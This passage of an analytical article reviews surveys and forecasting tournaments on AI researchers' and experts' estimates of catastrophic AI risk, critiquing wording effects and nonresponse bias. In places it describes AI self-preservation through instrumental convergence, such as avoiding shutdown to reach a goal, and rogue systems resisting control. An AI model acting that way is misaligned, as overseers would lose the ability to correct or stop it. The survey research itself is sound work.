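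*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round, which seems to be the latest with published results. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by January 2026. The 2023 answers are now three years old and were given less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

### How the 2023 round worked

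Grace and her colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They collected about 21,800 names and found 18,459 working email addresses. In a pilot, people offered $50 responded much more often than people offered nothing, so Grace's team offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. In October 2023, 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%, and 95% of them reached the end.

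To keep the survey short, the software gave most questions to a random subset of participants, but almost everyone answered two about catastrophe. For the first, participants assumed that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The second was about human extinction or similar disempowerment. Each person saw one of its three versions at random, so any large difference between the results must come from the wording.

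| Question (shortened) | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 9% | – | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23.0 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 26.0 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 41% |

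### A long tail, without two obvious camps

On the first question, about 42% of participants gave a probability below 5%, 20% gave from 5% to just under 10%, 28% gave from 10% to just under 25%, and the remaining 10% gave 25% or more. Answers become sparser as the probability rises, which is consistent with a single peak at the low end and a long tail. These bands are too broad to rule out smaller clusters, but they show no sign of a large second group near the top.

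The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the middle half of answers to the hundred-year question spanned 19.9 percentage points. Since people favour round numbers, the range was probably 0.1% to 20%. If so, about a quarter of participants gave 0.1% or less, which is close to Yann LeCun's position, so his view is fairly common among researchers. Roman Yampolskiy's 99% is much less typical. In a debate between the two, LeCun would represent far more of the field, though viewers would get the impression that both positions were equally unusual.

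Grace and her colleagues also compared "net optimists", who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, with "net pessimists", who thought the opposite. About 68% of participants were net optimists, and 48% of those still gave extremely bad, extinction-level outcomes at least a 5% chance. Because there were so many net optimists, they made up about 57% of everyone who gave that answer.

Of the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes, such as rapid growth in human flourishing. Many people on both sides were therefore unsure, but their views were not necessarily close. The 59% would include someone who gives 60% to extinction and 5% to extremely good outcomes, as well as someone who gives 20% to each.

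Participants were also unsure about some of the steps in the argument for catastrophe. Grace and her colleagues asked about the argument that AI systems could do nearly all research and so make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median participant gave it an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. They also asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median participant gave only one trait, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance. No more than 55% of participants chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

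Most of the disagreement is within groups, whether researchers are grouped by sector, experience or where they studied. The median was 5% in both academia and industry. Among people who had worked in their field for at least 20 years, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance or more, compared with 58% of all participants. On the extinction questions, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviations of 22 to 26 points.

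Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave modestly higher answers to the extinction questions, with a median of 9%, against 5% among those who had thought little about them. One table in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a much larger gap, with 71% of the first group giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of the second. The 71% is probably a mistake, because the next table gives the first group a median of 5% on the same question, and the median would be above 10% if 71% of them had answered above 10%.

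### What happens when the wording changes

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet participants asked about loss of control gave higher estimates, with a mean of 19.4% against 16.2% and a median twice as high. The same thing happened in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps a specific danger is easier to imagine than "future AI advances". The hundred-year deadline lowered the mean by only about two points, perhaps because participants expected most of the danger to come within a century or paid little attention to the date.

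These framing effects (changes in answers caused by a question's wording or format) are small compared with the differences between people who read the same version. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the version people saw accounts for less than 1% of the variance in their answers to the extinction question. Differences between these wordings therefore can't explain why one researcher says 1% and another says 40%.

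The question with five outcomes produced a mean of only 9% for its worst category, roughly half the figure for the extinction questions, although nearly the same people answered both. This result is harder to reconcile with the others because participants had to assume that machines would outperform humans at everything, which should have made catastrophe seem more likely. The worst category was also broader, since it could include disasters other than extinction or disempowerment. Some participants may have feared a catastrophe caused by weaker AI, but the format probably mattered too, because dividing 100% among five outcomes makes people think about the other four.

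The wording had much larger effects on forecasts of dates. Some participants estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. Half of each group gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance within a fixed number of years. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The table shows the medians, with the range of the middle 70% of answers in brackets.

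| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2–20) | 40 (10–100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7–50) | 70 (20–200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15–100) | 100 (35–500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0–50%) | 0% (0–10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4–75%) | 2% (0–30%) |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% (10–95%) | 10% (0–60%) |

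Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. But the median forecast for when this would have a 50% chance of happening was 20 years away for tasks and 70 years away for occupations. The questions also differed in other ways. Participants in the occupations group first made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last automated. This may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

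Answers also depended on whether the question asked for a number of years or a probability. When asked how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task, people typically said 20. When asked for the probability in 20 years, they typically said 30%, and the typical answer reached 50% only for 40 years.

A 50-year shift from a change in wording suggests that many participants didn't have a settled forecast and made one up from whatever the question brought to mind. If the wording moved every answer by the same amount, it would change the average but not the disagreement. Other influences, such as a recent news story, would push different people in different directions, adding noise that widens the spread. Grace herself lists experts' inconsistent and unreliable predictions among the survey's main weaknesses.

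The same may be true of the answers about extinction, although the three versions of that question gave fairly similar results. The survey's anonymized data are public, so researchers could check by comparing each person's answers to the two questions about catastrophe.

Adamczewski also combined the results for tasks and occupations. The middle half of participants gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. Part of that range comes from the difference between the two questions. Adamczewski acknowledges that "purists" might prefer to call expert opinion undefined or unstable rather than say that experts disagree.

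The choice of question even affects whether the field looks polarized. Adamczewski fitted a curve to each person's forecasts and used it to estimate the chance they gave to full automation by various years. When the question was about automating every occupation, the estimates for 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, which Adamczewski calls extremely polarized. Estimates for automating every task never split so strongly, although respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions.

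Researchers' probabilities can cluster near 0% and 100% even when the dates they expect don't fall into separate groups. Suppose ten researchers are each confident that full automation will arrive in a different year, with the years spaced evenly from 2050 to 2140. If asked for the chance that it arrives by 2095, five will say nearly 100% and five nearly 0%.

### Researchers who declined, and one who regretted taking part

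Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey soon after the results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He particularly objected to questions that required respondents to assume machines would outperform humans at every task, because not every researcher accepts this. In his view, almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

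Dietterich's objection applies to the question with five outcomes. Participants gave higher probabilities on the three extinction questions, which didn't include the assumption he objected to, so that assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results. He also doubted that most participants had carried out a careful risk analysis, and the framing effects suggest that he was right.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such talk distracts from more urgent problems. The version of the question that mentioned loss of control was slightly more specific than the others, and it made people more worried. But "inability to control" doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone, and a detailed scenario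 might have lowered the probabilities people gave.

Other critics objected that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has supported work on existential risk from AI, helped fund the survey. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to participants to reduce bias. As for leading questions, she notes that half the participants considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

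Grace also considers whether people who write 5% mean something far smaller, as the public's much lower answers in the "1 in X" format might suggest. She thinks someone who believed the risk was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. That is a reasonable defence of the median, but answers of 0% and 1% could still represent very different beliefs.

### Who is missing from the answers

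The response rate was 15%, so the most serious worry is nonresponse bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Even a small difference in response rates could change the headline result. About 58% of participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would be a minority of the people invited, and the true median would be below 5%. If researchers who gave at least 10% were twice as likely to respond as others, their true share would be about 23% instead of 38%.

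Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is smaller than this. Most people didn't know the survey would cover extinction, and few participants left once they found out. The median also doesn't seem to depend on people with a strong interest in AI risk. Among participants who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median on the extinction questions was still 5%.

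That check shows the result without the most interested participants, but not how people who declined because they found the subject silly or harmful would have answered. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such objections might explain about 10% of refusals, though she doubts the share is that high. Suppose it is 10%, and that all of these people would have put the probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5%. If the other nonrespondents resembled the participants, the median would stay at 5%, and the share of researchers giving a probability of at least 10% would fall from 38% to about 35%. Grace therefore seems right that this group has little effect.

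A further 492 people, possibly including Dietterich, opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them would have given less than 5%, including their answers would pull the median just below 5%. But many probably left for other reasons, because extinction didn't appear until the third page, and people could view only three pages before they had to answer something.

The researchers also looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her own invitation and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. The data partly support her, since people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the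 average person contacted. But highly cited participants gave similar answers to everyone else, so including more of them would probably change the results little.

Mitchell's other objection is harder to answer. The survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, so nobody invited the people who publish only there. Their views would have been missing even if everyone invited had responded. Some of them may worry much more about discrimination or surveillance than about extinction, so including them could widen the range of opinion.

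These biases, however large, affect the proportions but can't eliminate the disagreement, because more than 1,100 participants gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance and more than 1,000 gave them at least 10%.

### Changes between rounds

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023.

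Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast year for a 50% chance that machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the mean on the general extinction question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, even though earlier dates might be expected to increase worry by leaving less time to prepare. Dropouts may explain part of that fall. In 2022, more than a quarter of the 738 participants didn't finish, compared with 5% in 2023, and those who dropped out may have been less worried than those who stayed.

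About 35% of the 2023 participants said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys used different questions, so the size of any shift is unclear.

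### Why safety leaders give higher numbers

People who work on AI risk gave higher estimates in a much smaller survey. In February 2026, people due to attend a conference for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among conference authors in 2023, and the highest was 95%.

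The closest comparison is the hundred-year question from 2023, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 14%. The leaders' median and mean were each about 20 points higher, but not all of that gap is disagreement about AI. The leaders' question covered extinction and disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The leaders also answered more than two years later, after a period of rapid progress, and they disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

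The leaders disagree with each other more than the authors do when measured in percentage points, but less when measured in log-odds. The middle half of the leaders' answers ran from 14% to 50%, while the authors' probable range was 0.1% to 20%. In log-odds, the leaders' range is 1.8 and the authors' is 5.5. Almost all the leaders think the danger is large enough to matter, but they disagree about whether catastrophe is fairly unlikely or about as likely as not. The authors also disagree about whether the danger is worth considering at all.

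The leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in when they expected AGI explain only about 6% of the variance in those probabilities.

Safety researchers are partly self-selected for being worried, and this could explain most or all of the gap between the leaders and the authors. If the middle half of the authors' answers did run from 0.1% to 20%, the overall mean of 14.4% implies that the most worried quarter of authors averaged between 32% and 53%, compared with 34% for the leaders. So a group chosen at random from that quarter would, on average, give answers about as high as the leaders' or higher, even if working in AI safety changed no one's opinion.

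That calculation shows that selection alone could produce the gap, but other causes may have contributed. People who study the arguments for years may become more worried because the arguments are good, or because their colleagues are worried. The 2023 survey offers a little evidence on this. Authors who had thought "a lot" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, much closer to the other authors' median than to the leaders'. But "a lot" meant only enough to form their own views, which is far less thought than people give the subject when they make a career of it.

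The leaders and the authors do hold different beliefs, whatever the cause, but the cause matters to an outsider deciding whom to trust. The leaders' higher numbers are a much stronger reason to worry more if they changed their minds after studying the evidence than if they were already worried when they entered the field.

Researchers could separate these explanations by surveying the same AI doctoral students twice, five years apart. If the students who later go into AI safety already give higher probabilities of catastrophe than their classmates in the first survey, that difference is due to selection. If their answers rise more than their classmates' do after they enter the field, the rise is more likely due to the evidence they have seen or the influence of worried colleagues.

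## Surveys that ask about worries, concepts and policy

Katja Grace's team asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, so everyone who answered had to consider it, including people who had never worried about it. In the summer of 2024, a group at University College London (UCL) instead let AI researchers choose the subject themselves, and only about 3% brought up extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

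### What worries AI researchers most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the UCL group listed 165,226 people who had posted papers on AI and related subjects to a preprint server since 2020. They emailed a random 99,516 of them and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis covers only 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. These respondents are more varied than the conference authors in Grace's survey, because they include scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study its effects.

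One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The UCL group sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or roughly 126 people. Another 1.4% said nothing worried them.

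In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, contrasts the result with alarming headlines, but adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because slightly more people (4.0%) worried about aligning or controlling AI. Advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) also had separate categories. One answer in the safety category, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", could easily be a worry about existential risk.

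Together, these five categories would make up 12% of the total, slightly more than malicious use, if no answer belonged to more than one of them. The true share of people worried about catastrophe is probably lower, because some answers will have been in two categories and not everyone who mentions control is thinking of extinction. So the low rank of existential risk depends partly on how finely the UCL group divided the subject. But other worries would also rank higher if combined. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

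Karanam notes that few of the people who worried about misuse said what kind they meant. Some may have been thinking of engineered plagues and others of students cheating in exams. The 3% would exclude the first group, even though they were worried about catastrophe.

Expecting AGI doesn't seem to make most researchers name catastrophe as their main worry. About 51% of participants agreed that AGI is inevitable, although the survey didn't define AGI. Only 5% of those who agreed raised existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who didn't agree were much more likely to name hype (10%, compared with 2%).

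### A top worry and a 5% chance

The UCL group wrote that the range of views among researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", as Tech Brew (2025) reported. They think probability questions make this worse. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Grace's question about extinction treats researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that it also reveals little about how varied or uncertain researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. They cite sociological work suggesting that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed.

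The person who writes the question does decide which risk participants consider. The complaint about variety is weaker, because Grace's results showed that researchers' estimates ranged widely, even among optimists. An open question about one worry would not show that range, since a person who answers "misinformation" might put the chance of extinction at zero or at 20%.

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude from the answers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because naming a present-day worry isn't a forecast, and half the participants thought AGI was inevitable.

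Both surveys can be right. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a 95% chance that it fills the next election campaign with fabricated videos. She could sensibly name the videos as her main worry, particularly if she works on detecting them and has no idea how to prevent extinction. In the survey question, "most worries you" could mean the most likely harm, the worst, the soonest, or the one that bothers people most often.

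Still, the difference is surprisingly large. In Grace's 2023 survey, 58% of participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If the UCL participants had similar beliefs, at least 94% of those who would give such estimates named a worry other than existential risk. Yet a 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fabricated videos. Either most people don't worry in proportion to expected harm, which would be normal, or many of those who write 5% don't believe it firmly enough to affect what they worry about. The framing effects in Grace's survey make the second explanation plausible for at least some of them.

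A survey could separate these explanations by asking the same people for their main worry and their probability of extinction, in random order, and then asking them to explain any mismatch. Someone who says "it's unlikely and I can't do anything about it" has a stable belief, but someone who cuts their estimate from 5% to 0.01% probably doesn't.

### Two views of what AI is

Field tried to find the beliefs behind people's concern about AI risk, or their lack of it. Field emailed invitations to 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements based on common objections in 42 interviews with AI experts. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

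The table shows six of the statements. The last three columns give average ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
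| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers also came from the same fellowship programme as Field, so their averages are weak evidence of what safety researchers in general think.

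Agreement with the statement in the first row shows very little about how large someone thinks the risk is. Although 77% of participants agreed with it (78% in the paper's abstract), 43% thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. A researcher may think, for example, that newspapers exaggerate the danger and that people who build AI should still take it seriously.

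Field concludes that experts cluster around two worldviews. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems won't have goals, that people can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. The first group also wants AGI sooner than the second does.

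The evidence for this is that people who agree with one "tool" statement tend to agree with the others. But beliefs can be correlated without dividing people into camps. Height and weight are correlated, for example, yet most people are neither tall and heavy nor short and light. Ratings of the statement about tools averaged 3.06, with a standard deviation of 1.07, which could come from two peaks, one on each side of "neutral", or from a single peak at "neutral".

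Field's diagram of the two worldviews also shows only the five statements with the strongest correlations, which makes the division look neater than it would with all nine. For example, it omits the statement that some present or future AI systems may have a welfare that people should care about, which 57% of participants agreed with and which had little correlation with the others.

In a larger survey, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard used a statistical method to sort 2,352 AI scientists by their pattern of answers, and found more than two groups. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Another 21% were simply positive. An argument between an optimist and a pessimist would represent the 41% badly, because they agree with part of what each side says.

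### Does unfamiliarity make researchers less worried?

Field also tested whether experts knew some of the concepts that safety researchers use. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. For example, an AI system can't run a power station or cure a disease once someone has switched it off, so avoiding shutdown would help it achieve either goal, even if nobody had designed it to value its own survival.

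Only 21% of participants knew this concept well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly describes them as the share who had heard of it. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, which leaves 16% who knew a little. Participants were more familiar with the general problem of aligning AI, which 47% knew well or fairly well. Many participants were also unfamiliar with some established ideas in machine learning. For instance, 41% knew at most the name of Markov random fields, a standard type of statistical model.

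People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity explains about 5% of the variance in that opinion. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the people familiar with the term, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But so few participants knew the term that the 15% is probably only three or four people.

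Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That is possible, since people can't be persuaded by an argument they have never heard. But worry could also lead to knowledge of the research, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Jobs in AI safety could also produce the link between the two on their own, by attracting worried people and then teaching them the vocabulary.

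The same reasoning can be applied to the concerned group. The most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could say they worry because they don't understand how the technology works. The correlation alone doesn't establish either explanation.

Field's survey included an experiment in which participants rated the nine statements, read one of four short texts assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. One text was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI, another was a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a third was Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies. The fourth, for comparison, was a news story that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

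This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation. Just 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for knowing a field. But some participants' comments show that they understood the argument and rejected it. One objected to extrapolating a trend on a graph, saying the same reasoning would imply that transistors will eventually become impossibly small.

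People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of participants expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. Unfamiliarity is associated with low concern in Field's sample, but there is little reason to think it is the main cause. A better test would randomly assign some researchers to a course lasting several weeks that includes the best sceptical replies, then ask for their views again a few months later.

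### What researchers and policy experts want done

In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, the majority for slowing or stopping frontier development (work on the most advanced systems) combined supporters of quite different policies. A researcher who wants six more months of testing before each release would be in that majority, and so would one who wants a permanent ban.

According to Tech Brew, 29% of the UCL participants in 2024 supported developing AI as quickly as possible, and about four in ten opposed it. They answered before the rapid advances and security incidents of 2026. Like Grace's question about the speed of progress, this one also isn't directly comparable with the newer survey, because someone can oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" and still want fairly fast progress.

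*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, each of which worded its question differently. The share of American adults who said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. If researchers are equally sensitive to wording, a small majority for slowing down on one question could become a minority on another.

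Participants in Field's survey also disagreed about when, if ever, to build AGI. The options ran from never to as fast as possible, and there was little consensus within or between the professional groups.

Researchers agree more about the responsibilities of AI companies. About two thirds of the UCL participants thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, and more than 65% wanted some limit on the use of publicly available text and images for training. Working for a company made surprisingly little difference. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from creators, compared with 47% of academics.

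Most UCL participants also wanted advanced AI models to be open source. This is in some tension with their most common worry, malicious use, because anyone, including criminals, can download an open model. Some may think the benefits of openness outweigh that danger, or that concentrating power in a few companies is worse. The survey didn't define "open source", so others may have wanted something less than the full release of a model.

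O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about 77% of whom prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI. The 1,013 AI experts in a Pew Research Center survey were more optimistic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

Policy experts are pessimistic about whether governments will act in time. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts. They disagreed on most questions, but more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with the technology. More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. These are forecasts, so someone who strongly supports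 an international treaty and someone who opposes one could give the same answers.

In a 2026 survey of national security leaders by the Institute for Security and Technology, 93% favoured some regulatory standard for AI and 85% wanted oversight before systems reached dangerous capabilities. They disagreed much more about whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI built for cyber operations. About 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set the system up, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible.

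Across these surveys, respondents generally agree most on broad principles and less on how AI systems will behave. Part of the reason, as with open letters, is that broad wording is easy to accept. "Some regulatory standard" could mean a labelling rule or a licence to train large models, and many people who favour the first would oppose the second. General wording is less likely to hide disagreement about whether an AI system will resist being switched off, and that disagreement affects which standard people would choose.

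The table lists answers by the share of people who gave them. Small differences between rows mean little, because the surveys asked different groups at different times. A low share doesn't always mean everyone else disagreed, since many questions had a neutral option. The last row comes from an open question, where people rarely give the same answer.

| Answer (shortened) | Share | Who answered | Source |
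|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs some regulatory standard | 93% | National security leaders | Institute for Security and Technology |
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | AI researchers | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Oversight should come before dangerous capabilities | 85% | National security leaders | Institute for Security and Technology |
| Governance of AI will be fragmented | Over 80% | Foreign policy experts | CFR |
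| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | AI experts | Field |
| An acceptable balance of risk and benefit comes before pursuing AGI | 77% | AAAI members | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Scaling up current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI | 76% | AAAI members | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| A serious accident is the likeliest trigger for change | Over 70% | Foreign policy experts | CFR |
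| Creators of AI systems should be responsible for their effects | About 67% | AI researchers | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Some AI systems may have a welfare that matters | 57% | AI experts | Field |
| Frontier development should slow or stop | Over 50% | AI researchers | Sandle |
| AGI is inevitable | 51% | AI researchers | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | AI experts | Field |
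| Regaining control of a rogue cyber AI depends entirely on implementation | 48% | National security leaders | Institute for Security and Technology |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | AI experts | Field |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | AI experts | Field |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | AI experts | Field |
| Malicious use is the biggest worry | 11% | AI researchers | O’Donovan and colleagues |

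## Forecasting tournaments, panels and the Delphi study

Most respondents to surveys about AI risk work alone, spend a few minutes on each question and earn the same whatever they say. If haste causes much of the disagreement, people should disagree less when they have months to think, money at stake and opponents to argue with. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave participants all three in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

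The tournament ran from June to October, ending just before the release of ChatGPT. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, the two groups debated in mixed teams, and in the last stage each team saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout the tournament.

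The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations. For forecasts about dates after 2030, rewards depended on how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. This gave them a reason to understand their opponents, but no direct financial reason to report their own long-run beliefs carefully.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives each group's median forecasts. In the table, a catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

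| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.3 | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts grows in percentage points for later dates but shrinks as a ratio. The experts gave extinction by 2030 a probability 200 times as high as the superforecasters did, but both groups considered it extremely unlikely.

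According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from more general differences, such as how fragile people think civilisation is, or whether they write larger numbers when they are unsure.

In the teams' written explanations, some participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that there are many possible methods, including engineered diseases, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Teams also disagreed about whether people would put AI in charge of critical systems. Some expected the danger to be obvious enough to prevent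 this, while others expected the efficiency gains to be too tempting.

The two groups were much closer on priorities. Participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 extra researchers, among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, so someone who put the risk from AI at 0.38% could have supported the same grant as someone who put it at 3%. The institute also asked how participants would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded in 2022, even though they considered nuclear war the greater threat.

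### What four months of argument changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and felt freer to do so about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As support, Karger and colleagues note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

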